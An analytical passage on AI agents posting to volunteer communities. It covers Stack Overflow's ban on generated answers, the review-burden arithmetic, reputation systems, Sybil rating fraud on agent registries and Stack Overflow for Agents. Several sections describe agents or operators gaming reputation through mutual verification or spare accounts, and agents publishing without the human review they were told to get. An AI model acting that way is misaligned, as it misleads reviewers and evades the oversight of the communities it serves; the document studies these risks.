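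An AI label solves this if the project uses it to keep agents' answers in a separate column. Astronomers who only want to know a galaxy's shape may welcome those answers, especially for the millions of pictures that volunteers will never reach. But researchers also use volunteers' answers to train classification software and measure how well it works. If agents' answers are mixed in, the software is tested partly against the output of other software, and may score well by repeating that software's mistakes. Whether an agent may classify a galaxy therefore depends on how the answer will be used, and the operator has to ask the people running the project before the agent starts.

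## Quality and the review burden: Stack Overflow's ban on generated answers

Stack Overflow's *Policy* bars all AI-generated posts, and people who keep posting them face sanctions "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". Yet for most of what volunteers produce, unlike testimony or a vote, it seems that a good contribution should be welcome whoever made it. If a programmer asks why a script crashes and a reply fixes it, the programmer has what they came for, whether a person or an AI wrote the reply.

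The claim is hard to dispute when somebody already knows that the contribution is good. But on a volunteer site, unpaid people first have to work out which answers are good.

### A ban made over a weekend

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By 5 December, Stack Overflow's moderators had banned answers generated with it. They explained that these answers were often wrong, typically looked plausible, and took almost no effort to produce. Many people posting them lacked the expertise or willingness to check them first. Users posted thousands within days, and showing that one was wrong often took a close reading by someone who knew the subject well.

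These reasons explain the clause about acceptable posts. Volunteers would have had to read every generated answer closely to keep the good ones and delete the bad ones, and they did not have time. The moderators instead decided to deal with "users, rather than individual posts". Once they believed someone was pasting from ChatGPT, they could stop that person without checking forty answers one by one. The ban also covers people who write their own answer and have AI reword it, presumably because the result looks much the same to a moderator.

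Only some of the moderators were around that weekend, and they called the ban temporary because they didn't think they had the right to impose a permanent one. Members then backed it heavily. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ban received a net score of 5,249 upvotes, the highest on record in the network's forum for discussing its own rules. The company, Stack Exchange, let each of its other sites choose its own policy. Where a site permits AI text, the poster has to cite it like anyone else's work.

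Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, tested whether generated answers were as bad as the moderators thought. They put 517 Stack Overflow questions, some popular and some obscure, to the free version of ChatGPT and checked its replies sentence by sentence. They found errors in 52% of the replies. Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The programmers overlooked the errors 39% of the time and preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, often because it was thorough and well written.

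Twelve people is a small group, and an answer with one wrong sentence may still solve the problem. The figures also describe GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, rather than current models. But they support the moderators' 2022 claim that the answers were often wrong and that readers often couldn't tell.

### Moderators on strike

On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to change how they enforced the ban. Its instructions, which Stack Exchange (2023) later published and the user starball reproduced, said that AI detectors wrongly flagged far too many posts on the network and that the resulting suspensions were biased by people's native language. *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, a notice to members of a sister site for system administrators, explains that moderators could no longer act against a post on the grounds that it looked AI-generated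 or that a detector had flagged it. They could still remove answers for poor quality, so they had to go back to reading every answer on its merits.

The company's worry was serious. Honest people are punished when a detector mistakes their second-language English for machine writing, and human moderators make the same mistake, as those at AskHistorians found. But one Stack Overflow moderator replied that the team had seen that detectors were unreliable within about two weeks of the first flood of generated answers. The private rules also went well beyond detectors and blocked nearly all removals of posts for being AI-generated.

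Moderators across the network went on strike on 5 June. DevClass, a trade news site, reported that their main complaints were that they felt unable to do their job of checking quality and that the company had forced the policy on them without proper consultation. Scholtz and colleagues count 125 moderators among the signatories of the strike letter and say the company overturned the ban. That is slightly too strong, because the rule remained, although the moderators lost most of their power to enforce it.

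The strike lasted nine weeks and gave some idea of how much the volunteers normally did. The strikers stopped closing questions and handling the flags that members put on bad posts. About four weeks in, the network's mathematics site had more than 500 flags waiting, a number that one of its moderators had never seen.

Under the settlement of 2 August, moderators may remove a post if it shows one strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones. A first offence brings a warning, and later ones bring longer suspensions. The company also agreed to warn people who paste text into the answer box, because many suspended users hadn't known about the ban. The list of signs stays private so people can't use it to evade detection. This seems a fair compromise, though a wrongly accused user can't see which sign counted against them, and the list needs revising whenever new models write differently.

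DevClass noted that under the settlement the company would also keep providing copies of the site's content, but might try to charge firms that build language models. By then it was also building AI products on its members' answers. It had announced OverflowAI, a set of AI features, in July 2023, during the strike. In May 2024 it announced a deal to supply content to OpenAI, and Scholtz and colleagues report that the announcement reached a net score of minus 1,065. In one popular comment, a user asked what members got for curating "a multi-billion dollar corporation's data set". Some members defaced their own old answers in protest, which probably made more work for the moderators who restored them.

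A later experiment took more account of the reviewers. According to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, a tool called Answer Assistant drafts answers with AI but hides them until members have verified and edited them. It was to run at first only on sites whose moderators had agreed, which gave communities a say in whether to take on the work. Volunteers still do the checking, so the tool helps only if correcting a draft takes less time than writing an answer.

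The July 2026 version of the policy still banned generated answers. The company has since opened a separate site, Stack Overflow for Agents, where agents can exchange solutions, but operators still can't use agents to answer people's questions on the main site.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Suppose a share p of the contributions from some source is good. Each good one saves people v minutes, and checking each contribution, good or bad, takes r minutes. The community gains time only if pv is greater than r. If v = 15 and r = 10, more than two thirds of the contributions have to be good.

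Suppose 60 such contributions arrive a day. If 80% are good, those 48 save 720 minutes and checking all 60 takes 600, for a gain of 120 minutes. If 60% are good, they save 540 minutes, and the community loses 60 minutes a day even though most contributions are good. In the study by Kabir and colleagues, at most 48% of ChatGPT's answers were free of errors. At that rate the community loses nearly three hours a day, so on these numbers the moderators were right to ban generated answers.

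The sum so far assumes that reviewers catch every bad contribution. Let m be the share of bad ones they miss, and c the minutes that each missed one costs its readers. The net gain per contribution is then:

pv − r − (1 − p)mc

The 39% from Kabir and colleagues can serve as m, although their programmers were comparing answers and a practised reviewer may do better. For c, if five people read each answer, a good one saves each of them three minutes, which gives the 15 minutes above. A wrong one wastes 20 minutes of each reader's time in confused debugging, so c is 100 minutes. With 80% good answers, the gain of 120 minutes a day becomes a loss of 348 minutes, and the community breaks even only when about 91% are good.

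Who does the checking also matters a great deal. The table shows the minutes the community gains or loses each day from 60 drafts if they are posted unchecked, if volunteers check them, or if the operator checks them and posts only those that pass. The operator is assumed to miss as many errors as the volunteers would, and the operator's own time is not counted.

| Good drafts | Nobody checks | Volunteers check | Operator checks |
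| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −1,860 | −996 | −396 |
| 80% | −480 | −348 | +252 |
| 95% | +555 | +138 | +738 |

If an agent is right 80% of the time, its drafts are a burden when volunteers check them but a help when the operator does. At 95%, volunteers would do better not to check every post, because ten hours of reading would catch only about two bad answers. A community that trusts an agent this much should move to spot checks. But first it has to learn that the agent is right 95% of the time. By the rule of thumb that applied to Wikipedia's bot trials, someone would have to check about 60 answers in a row without finding a mistake.

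These totals also combine the time readers save with the time reviewers spend. A popular answer may have thousands of readers, so v can be far larger than 15, and a site can show a large net saving of time while its reviewers wear themselves out. In the first example, volunteers spend ten hours a day so that other people can save twelve. They may be glad to do this, but an operator has no right to assume it.

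### What happened on sites that banned AI

By April 2023, 18 of the nearly 180 sites in the Stack Exchange network had banned AI-generated answers. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) matched 15 of the 18 with 85 sites that had no ban but were similar in age, number of questions, share of questions answered and other traits. They then compared how activity changed in each group between 30 November 2022 and 8 April 2023.

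If weekly questions rose by five on a site with a ban and fell by five on similar sites without one, this method would estimate that the ban added ten questions a week. It removes the effects of anything that influenced all the sites equally, such as ChatGPT's growing popularity. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Ma and colleagues found no significant difference between them in the weeks just before the bans, which supports this assumption, although some sites banned AI so early that there were few such weeks to compare.

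After a ban, sites received about 13% more questions, and the number of answers per question didn't change significantly. But the share of questions that got a solution within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points from an average of about 16%. An answer counted as a solution if the asker marked it as solving the problem. A site with 100 questions and 16 of these quick solutions a week before the ban would have 113 questions and 14 or 15 quick solutions after it.

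Both effects appeared only on sites outside science and technology, such as those on arts, culture and everyday life. On those sites, the number of questions rose by more than a fifth and the share with a timely accepted answer fell by 6.7 percentage points. Ma and colleagues suggest that people on these sites care more about hearing from a person. They also think ChatGPT could write a passable answer to a question of opinion, while technical answers needed human work with or without a ban.

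To test this, Ma and colleagues had two people rate ChatGPT's answers to 1,612 older questions from across the network. Where the ratings were low, bans brought more questions and didn't slow the answers. Where the ratings were high, bans brought no significant increase in questions, and the share with a timely accepted answer fell by about 5 percentage points. They also expected bans to attract questions mainly on sites where people value conversation, but the evidence for that is weak. The estimated rise was about as large on the less sociable sites, but too uncertain to be statistically significant.

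The slower answers may be less harmful than they appear. Askers can accept plausible but wrong answers, so some of the quick solutions that disappeared may have been mistakes. Questions on the non-technical sites also became longer and more subjective after the bans, and such questions take longer to answer. When Ma and colleagues used a method designed for rules that start on different dates, the effects across all sites were no longer significant, though the non-technical sites still showed both effects.

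None of this measures the effect of Stack Overflow's own ban. The busiest week at any site in the matched sample had about 525 questions, while Stack Overflow received 109,120 in November 2022 (Cornelißen 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*). Ma and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Zheng, based mostly on Stack Overflow data, in which questions and answers both fell after the ban. *Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with Reddit and found that people changed how they wrote answers. Neither result shows whether readers got more correct answers.

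It is also unclear how many people obeyed the bans. Ma and colleagues ran a detector over 230,000 answers and flagged 3.6% as AI-generated. The share fell on sites with a ban and rose slightly elsewhere, but the exact figures may be unreliable, given the company's complaints about detectors. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) counted uses of 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", in 3.8 million answers on 170 sites. By spring 2023, their use was about 14% above the earlier trend.

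Use of the words rose by about 29%, compared with similar ordinary words, on the third of sites where people edited answers least, and didn't rise at all on the third where they edited most. The difference was linked to how often people revised their own answers, not to how often others corrected them. Perhaps people who revise their answers are less inclined to paste them from a chatbot, but Liu couldn't observe who used AI. Liu also had no record of which sites had bans, so the study can't show whether bans worked.

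### Where the questions went

Stack Overflow received 969 questions in September 2026, against 207,169 in March 2014, its busiest month. The number had already fallen by almost half by the month of ChatGPT's release, so neither the ban nor the generated answers it was meant to stop fits the timing of the decline very well. Cornelißen reports that many commenters blame the earlier fall on moderators who closed questions quickly and members who were harsh with beginners.

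The much steeper fall since then probably has more to do with people asking chatbots instead. Liu summarises earlier work that found Stack Overflow's activity fell sharply compared with similar forums, especially on topics where the model could answer the questions. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) cites a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where reading and editing declined more for articles that overlapped heavily with what ChatGPT would write. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, in which 64% of developers said they visited less often for simple questions.

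Stack Overflow's ban couldn't stop people from taking their questions to a chatbot, and lifting it wouldn't bring those people back. If the results from the smaller sites apply to Stack Overflow at all, the ban may even have kept a few questions on the site that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

An agent's contributions affect the site more now that traffic has fallen. In November 2022, the site received about 3,600 questions a day, and hardly anyone would have noticed 60 extra answers. In September 2026 it received about 32 a day, so 60 answers from one agent would be nearly two for every new question.

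Reviewers are also leaving. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate (reported in The News International, *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds*, 2026). They are often best able to tell that a plausible answer is wrong, so the remaining reviewers may need longer for each answer and miss more errors.

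### When most generated answers are right

Current models are far more accurate than GPT-3.5, and an agent can run its code before posting it. The 2022 complaint that generated answers were too often wrong is therefore much weaker now. The complaint that posters can't verify what they paste is also much weaker, at least where the operator attaches a test that others can repeat.

The effort of reviewing answers hasn't fallen nearly as much. A reviewer who knows that one answer in twenty is wrong still has to check every answer to find the wrong ones. Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, because it is hard to stay suspicious after thirty correct answers in a row.

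Better models also make a generated answer less valuable to the site. An asker who could have had the same reply from a chatbot in ten seconds gains little from finding it on Stack Overflow. Suppose v drops from 15 minutes to 5 while a review still takes 10. The community then loses 5 minutes on every answer it checks, even if all of them are correct (p = 1). To be worth reviewing, an agent's answer would have to contribute something that the asker's own chatbot didn't.

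Cornelißen points out that a chatbot's solution ends up in one person's chat history, while a public Stack Overflow thread has a date, objections, and perhaps a comment that the fix stopped working in version 3. If agents posted what they found, the next person with the problem could benefit, which is a good argument for letting agents share solutions somewhere. But much of an old thread's usefulness comes from the people who tried the answer and reported back. An agent adds some of that if it posts test results with its fix, but very little if it posts only a fluent explanation.

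Another reason to keep generated answers separate is that readers may need an independent check. Stack Overflow says some developers now visit the site to verify answers they got from an AI. If the answer they find there came from the same model, they are comparing the model with itself and learn almost nothing from agreement. This would be a problem even with very accurate models. A label would mostly solve it if posters were honest about using AI.

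A total ban therefore still makes sense for a site with few reviewers and no easy way to tell tested answers from untested ones. Its drawback is that it also turns away careful people who ran the code and would have helped someone. How long the ban remains justified depends less on how capable the models become than on whether operators will take over the checking.

### What an operator owes the reviewers

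On Stack Overflow, an agent's operator should obey the ban. Where a community does accept agents' work, the review burden suggests that the operator should limit the volume, test each contribution before posting it, and do the checking that would otherwise fall to volunteers.

The limit on agents' posts should depend on how much the volunteers can review. Suppose a small forum's volunteers have 300 minutes a day for review, and posts by people take up 240 of them. That leaves time for six agent posts at ten minutes each. If agents submit 60 a day, the backlog grows by 54 a day, or 378 a week, and people's posts get stuck in the same queue.

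All agents together have to share the six posts. Ten operators who each send six would fill the queue just as one operator sending sixty would, and none of them could tell from their own account. The community therefore has to set the total, much as GitHub now lets maintainers cap open pull requests. Where there is no cap, an operator can have the agent submit one contribution and wait until someone has dealt with it before sending the next. Caps can delay an urgent fix, and a limit on the number of posts tempts operators to make each one longer, so the community should also ask for short contributions.

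Before posting code, the agent should run it in the version the asker uses and include the commands and output in the answer. Before a factual claim is posted, someone should open the source. Having the agent reread its answer is not enough. If the agent can't test an answer, the operator should normally hold it back. In the 80% example above, a check that catches 61% of the errors raises the share of posted answers that are good from 80% to 91%.

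Tests that the agent writes for itself are weaker evidence than they look. If it has misunderstood the question, it may build the same misunderstanding into its test, and the wrong code will pass. An operator who knows the subject should therefore read every answer at first, and switch to checking a sample only after a long run without mistakes. If the operator doesn't know the subject, they should find a reviewer who does before the agent starts.

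Operators remain responsible for their agents' answers after posting. If volunteers find that three of an agent's forty answers are wrong, the operator should stop the agent and recheck the other thirty-seven, rather than leave volunteers to find any other mistakes. Wikipedia already asks something similar of bot operators.

Hobbyists can still meet this requirement by posting less. Someone with one free hour can check six drafts and post the ones that pass. A hobbyist can't spend ten hours a day checking 60 drafts, but if the operator doesn't check them, either volunteers will have to or readers will get the errors.

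## Reputation: what a score can say about an agent

If an operator's first sixty answers were all correct, a reviewer has some reason to read the sixty-first less closely. Communities usually record this history in a reputation system, which turns an account's past conduct into points, badges or privileges. The designers of these systems could assume that an account belonged to one person, who would be much the same next month. But an agent's account can keep its name and points while the operator swaps the model, rewrites the instructions or sells the account to a stranger.

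### Four jobs for one number

Members use a reputation score to predict how an account will behave. The score also rewards past work, unlocks permissions, and gives its holder something to lose. One score can serve all these purposes tolerably well for a person, because the person who did the work also wants the credit, uses the permissions, and would mind losing the account. This may not be true of an agent, so communities have to consider each purpose separately.

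A reputation score can be a poor predictor of an agent's future work because the model behind the agent can change. Say an agent has made 1,000 good contributions when its operator moves it to a cheaper model that gets half of them wrong. After another 111 contributions, about 55 of them bad, the account's lifetime record is still 95% good. A new account running the same model would have looked unreliable after ten. People get worse too, through boredom or a grudge, but rarely overnight. Many agents can also change on the same day, when the company behind their model updates it, which doesn't happen with people. Most updates are probably improvements, so an old score may well understate how good an agent is now, but a reader can't tell from the score whether the agent has got better or worse.

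In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) distinguish the level of a reputation from its maturity, the amount of evidence behind it. A 95% record from 20 contributions is worth less than the same record from 2,000. For an agent, it would make sense to count only the evidence since its last substantial change.

Points are also a reward. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which people share what they know when benefits such as reputation, reciprocity or belonging outweigh the time it takes. An agent will normally do its next task whether or not anyone upvoted the last one, so points can only motivate its operator. Rewarding the operator may be fair, since somebody who spends a weekend checking an agent's output has done real work. But people value points partly because they are scarce, and if an agent collects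 in a week what took a volunteer five years, the volunteer's points mean less. A community can thank operators without ranking their agents alongside its members.

Granting privileges based on a score is harder to justify. Stack Overflow lets members with enough points edit other people's posts because writing good answers suggests good judgement, and because earning the points takes a while. It limits the gain from votes and suggested edits to 200 points a day, according to its help page. An agent that hit that limit daily would reach 2,000 points, the old threshold for editing any post, in ten days. It could then edit thousands of posts before anyone looked. In Stack Overflow's version for teams, members lose a privilege once they fall below its threshold, but an account far above the threshold can do a lot of damage before its score falls that far. Wikipedia's approach of approving a bot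 for one task, at a stated speed, suits agents better than granting general privileges based on a score.

Whether a score makes exclusion costly depends mostly on how easily the holder can get another account.

### The price of a fresh start

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model a large community whose members meet in random pairs. Each member can cooperate with or cheat the other, and can see the record attached to the other's current name. If names are permanent, members can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated last time. If members can easily change names, a cheater can return as a newcomer, so the record deters nobody unless members treat newcomers worse than veterans.

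If all members stopped cooperating after the first offence, one troublemaker or one typing mistake would end cooperation across the whole community. A more robust convention is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment at first. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better. The loss, as a share of what full cooperation would bring, is α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of members who leave and are replaced each period. The community loses about 5% if a tenth of members leave each period, and about 14% if a quarter do. Much of this loss falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

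The suspicion can be unpleasant. Friedman and Resnick retell how someone posing as a 15-year-old girl deceived an online group of about 400 parents of premature babies. Afterwards many parents stopped posting. The group began to verify that members had premature babies, and the atmosphere put off some new arrivals.

A simpler sum than the one in their model gives an idea of how much a ban can deter. Suppose an established account is worth v to its operator in each period, and a new account is worth nothing until n periods have passed. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the operator gives to the next period compared with this one. Starting again then costs:

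v + vδ + vδ² + … + vδⁿ⁻¹ = v(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ)

With v = 1, δ = 0.9 and n = 10, the operator loses about 6.5 periods' worth of the account's value. With no waiting period, the operator loses nothing, however good the old reputation was. An impatient operator also loses little, only about 2 periods' worth for the same ten-period wait when δ = 0.5.

This is why a very low score adds little. On Stack Internal, the company's product for private organisations, everyone starts with one point and can't fall below it. Where accounts are free, a lower minimum wouldn't achieve much, because anyone who fell below one point could open a new account.

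The operator also has to get caught. If moderators notice a given piece of misconduct one time in four, the expected cost falls from 6.5 to about 1.6, and anything that gains the operator more than that is worth trying. (This assumes the operator only cares about the account, which is often untrue of people.)

How a community measures a newcomer's waiting period matters more for agents than for people. If newcomers have to make fifty good contributions, an agent might finish in an afternoon. A rule that accounts must be a year old, like the one on r/opensource, makes an agent wait as long as anyone else, but ten accounts can age at the same time.

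Spare accounts make bans a much weaker deterrent. Suppose an operator needs one working account and keeps nine others in reserve while they age. When moderators ban the first, the operator switches to the second and loses almost nothing, as long as spares mature faster than moderators find them. People can do this too, but keeping ten accounts plausibly active is tedious work that agents can take over.

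Such a Sybil attack also lets the accounts vouch for one another. But the operator stands to lose much more if moderators can tell that the accounts belong together. Suppose all ten are in use, each worth 1 a period, and moderators ban them all. The operator loses about 65, so even a one-in-four chance of detection makes the expected loss about 16. Making newcomers wait for ever would raise the loss on a single account only from 6.5 to 10. Linking accounts to their operator therefore does more to deter the operator than lengthening the wait, and it doesn't make honest newcomers wait longer.

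A good reputation can also increase the incentive to cheat. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, an agent with a better record gets more business, so it has more to gain by cheating once and restarting. An operator has a similar incentive when its agent's edits no longer get much scrutiny. Gatta and colleagues consider requiring a deposit that the operator forfeits for misconduct, which makes cheating less attractive but also makes honest work more expensive. Friedman and Resnick found that an entry fee large enough to deter rich members keeps out poor ones. Similarly, a deposit large enough to worry a company would probably exclude most hobbyists.

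### Contributors who can't be embarrassed

Forums with free accounts are in a better state than these figures would lead us to expect, partly because most people dislike looking foolish. Someone who sends a maintainer a broken patch is embarrassed when the maintainer points it out, and opening a new account wouldn't change that. They probably check the next patch because of the embarrassment, without thinking about their score.

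In a satirical internet standard for "artificial contributors", Nesbitt (2026) notes that existing guidelines were written on the assumption that a contributor "could experience embarrassment". An agent can apologise well, but the apology is poor evidence that it will behave differently next time. The standard limits agents to two apologies per review thread because further ones "do not constitute a fix".

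The operator can still be embarrassed if they are paying attention and people know whose agent it is. Nesbitt holds that the agent itself can never be bound, and therefore puts every duty on the operator. Nesbitt acknowledges that this leaves a serious gap, because all the rules depend on operators disclosing their agents, and most operators willing to do that would have behaved well anyway.

Many operators are careless rather than dishonest, and putting their name to an agent gives them a reason to take more care. But nobody can shame an operator they can't find, so the effect of reputation depends largely on what the agent's identity is tied to.

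### Identifiers for agents and credentials for people

An agent identifier is a lasting label that lets others recognise the same agent each time they meet it and, ideally, know who operates it. The largest trial so far, in commerce, is Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for registering agents on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). Each agent gets a number and an owner, and clients can leave ratings under that number.

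Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. More than 170,000 agents had registered in a few months. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of them had a valid description file listing at least one working address where anyone could reach them, so an identifier isn't even good evidence that an agent exists.

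The ratings were worse. The rules stop owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account and rate the agent from there. The typical fee for a rating was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as taking part in coordinated Sybil behaviour. Without those reviewers' ratings, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum and 87% on Base, another of the three blockchains, had no ratings left. Such flagging can catch innocent accounts, but even if the true share of Sybil reviewers were much lower, the ratings would offer little to rely on. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a typical threshold for trust.

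These agents sell services, so their owners have more to gain from a false rating than most people on a volunteer forum do. But a forum account is usually free.

The standard also shows that a stable number guarantees little about the agent it identifies. Each identity is a token that its owner can sell, and because ratings are attached to the number, the buyer acquires the reputation too. The owner can also keep the number but replace the file that describes the agent.

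*AgentValve*, a design for payments between agents, deals with Sybils by limiting the total trust that honest participants extend to any cluster of accounts, so new accounts inside the cluster can't increase that total. A wiki could use a simple form of this idea. If members have vouched for an operator to make five unreviewed edits a day, all the operator's accounts would share those five edits, however many accounts there are.

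This needs some way to recognise an operator. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, and some versions also guarantee that nobody gets two. Friedman and Resnick described a forerunner, the "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, and explained how to issue it without revealing who holds which name. They compare it to a letter in an envelope:

1. A member writes a new pseudonym on a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper.
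2. The member signs the outside with their real name and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that this person has never had a pseudonym for this community, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter.
4. The member opens the returned envelope and shows the signed letter to the community.

The community knows that the pseudonym belongs to one person who can't get another, and encryption keeps the issuer from knowing which pseudonym it signed. The issuer can still guess whose it is if it appears an hour after someone asked for one, so cautious members have to wait before using theirs. The issuer also knows who has applied, which is itself revealing if the community is for people with HIV.

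Ford and Strauss argue that trouble online comes from disposable identities, not from anonymity. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each leaves with one pseudonym. Nobody has to show identity papers, but attending is hard for anyone who is housebound or lives far away.

For volunteer communities, the most worrying risk may be that a wrongful ban becomes permanent. Today, a person whom moderators ban as a suspected bot can appeal or, if that fails, open another account. If each person can get only one identifier in a lifetime, they can only appeal. When several support groups share one system, a wrongful ban from one may shut the person out of all of them. Communities that adopt such credentials need a better appeals process than most have now.

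Like Reddit's passkey checks, a credential doesn't show who is typing, and its holder could rent it out. Credentials are more useful for counting the people who operate agents than for keeping machines out. One person could run several agents, all tied to a single pseudonym that they can't replace. A company with a thousand willing employees could still evade this limit, but it would have to involve all of them in the deception.

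Operators' privacy is also at risk. An identifier that works everywhere would let anyone connect a person's agent on a patients' forum with the same person's agent on an employer's software project. A separate identifier for each community avoids this, but lets a banned operator start afresh in another community. For small communities, separate identifiers still seem the better choice.

### Where to attach the score

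A community that admits agents has roughly four options, which it can also combine.

| Design | What readers can predict from it | What a ban costs the operator | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No score for agents | Nothing; they look at the log or the work itself | Access for that agent | A reliable agent gets no easier review |
| A separate score for each agent | The next contribution, if nothing has changed | The time needed to build up another agent | Cheap to restart |
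| A score attached to the operator | How careful the operator is | Standing built up over years | New operators have little to lose |
| A score that lapses when the model changes | The next contribution, more reliably | Very little just after a lapse | Someone has to test the agent again |

A community can reasonably do without a score. Wikipedia's bot approvals, for example, don't depend on points. For a small forum with two or three agents, a moderator's memory is probably enough.

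A score that lapses when an agent's model changes gives readers the most relevant evidence, but it is a poor deterrent. An operator banned the day after a lapse loses nothing, because the old account would have had to wait as long as a new one. Rechecking can also take volunteers a lot of time. If they need to check sixty answers before trusting the new model, at ten minutes each, every change takes ten hours, or sixty hours a year if the operator changes models every two months. The rule also gives operators a reason to conceal a change, or to keep an outdated model because it has a good score.

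Before switching models, the operator could do most of that testing privately by running the new model on sixty old tasks with known answers, then publish the results. Volunteers would then check a few new contributions rather than sixty. The operator chooses the tasks, so the results aren't proof, but the work moves to the person who wanted the change. This won't help when the model's supplier changes it without telling anyone.

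Attaching the score to the operator is the best way to make exclusion matter, because the operator stays the same even if the agent changes. It is less useful for predicting how an agent will behave, since someone may write superb answers about databases and run a bad agent, or run an excellent agent without writing any answers themselves. Combining the operator's points with the agent's would mislead readers about both.

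It probably makes sense to keep separate but linked records for the agent and its operator. Readers would judge the agent's next contribution by a dated log of what its current version has done, while permissions and bans would be tied to the operator. An honest mistake by the agent would go on the agent's record, but the operator would be held responsible for ignoring complaints about it or hiding a change of model. Moderators would have to tell carelessness from bad luck, as they already do with people.

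### Stack Overflow for Agents

The company behind Stack Overflow has tried something close to this. On 10 June 2026 it opened a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, separate from the main site, which bans generated answers. According to the company's announcement (Stack Overflow, 2026), an agent that solves a problem usually forgets the solution when the session ends, and another agent spends twenty minutes finding it again. Mozilla has a similar open-source project called cq (InfoQ, 2026).

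An agent is supposed to search the site before attempting anything difficult. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post. The post may be a question, a "TIL" ("today I learned") that records one fix and how the agent found it, or a "blueprint" for a design that works in many similar cases. Under the site's instruction file, the agent should show the draft to its human for review before publishing it. According to the developer's blog post *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, other agents that later try the advice can report that it worked as written, worked with changes or didn't work, and these reports count more than votes.

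The announcement's slogan is "Verification, not creation, is what earns reputation". This is a good idea because agents can produce posts with almost no effort, while trying out a fix takes at least some effort and gives others new information. The detailed rules are less strict than the slogan. According to Stack Overflow's instruction file, authors also gain reputation when other users' agents vote for a post or confirm that it helped. Misleading contributions lose reputation, and activity among a user's own agents earns none. Whether different users' agents could game the system by verifying one another for points is a separate question.

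Each post also has a trust score. In a later version of the file, Stack Overflow treats a score of 60 or more as trusted and a negative score as a sign of risk, and agents can inspect the votes and reports behind each score. Scoring posts avoids much of the trouble with agents' reputations. If three people's agents have confirmed a fix for a particular version of a library, the fix still works when its author switches to a worse model. A post can go out of date as the software changes, but readers can at least check for that. In the file, Stack Overflow sensibly tells agents to use trust as a guide to what to read first, and to treat every post as untrusted.

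The reports are weaker evidence than they seem because, as *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* points out, an agent can wrongly believe that a fix worked. Requiring test output with each report would help, and so would showing which reports came from the same model.

An agent can post only after an owner claims it by logging in with a Stack Overflow account. The announcement describes the agent's accuracy as "directly tied" to the owner's established reputation. This is a little unclear, since the instruction file gives the agent its own score and describes how that score changes, but not how the owner's does. The owner's name and points appear beside the agent, so other users can see whose it is.

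How much this deters an owner depends on their score. Someone with 30,000 points earned over a decade has a lot to lose. The announcement's example is an agent called JonnyFive, owned by the company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, who has a score of 101. New accounts start with one point, and experienced users of other sites in the network get a bonus of 100, so an owner could have 101 without having answered anything on Stack Overflow.

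The human review is also only an instruction to the agent. The agent might post without asking for approval, and an owner can approve drafts without reading them. Still, the design means a person is supposed to see every post before it goes up, which is more than most communities can get from an agent's operator.

Early use was small. Within a week of the launch, Stack Overflow's own counter showed 275 registered agents, 242 posts and 191 votes. At least 51 posts therefore had no votes, so few trust scores can have rested on much evidence. By late November, one directory of add-ons for agents showed 497 installations of the instruction file. That figure leaves out agents that fetched the file straight from the site, but it doesn't suggest rapid uptake.

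The people who built the original site were unimpressed by the new platform. *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* records that the announcement on the company's discussion forum had a score of minus 48 in June and all twelve replies were critical. Members asked how the company meant to make money from the platform. They also noticed that its terms of service banned AI agents from using it and that the new posts, unlike answers on the main site, didn't carry an open licence. Some of this criticism came from distrust that had built up after the moderators' strike and the deal with OpenAI. But the complaint about the licence is fair, because people and agents who verify posts without pay might expect the results to stay free for others to reuse.

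### What agents make of one another

People in a village or on a small mailing list know who is reliable because they talk about it, so reputation doesn't need points. Moltbook, the social network where only agents post, offers a chance to see whether agents also talk about who is reliable.

*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit forums on the same topics during Moltbook's first two weeks. The most active 1% of agents produced 48% of the content, against 13.5% for the top 1% on Reddit, and one agent posted 4,219 times, or about 300 times a day. A third of the agents posted in more than one community, compared with 0.5% of the people. Individual agents were also easier to tell apart by their writing than people were, mainly because some very prolific agents had unusual styles.

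Agents that appear often, in several places, with a recognisable voice could easily acquire reputations. But an agent's voice comes partly from a prompt, which its operator can rewrite and others can copy, so a familiar style is weak evidence that the same agent is behind it. Goyal and colleagues cite work suggesting that only a minority of Moltbook's active agents were autonomous, so some reputations there may have been earned by operators rather than agents.

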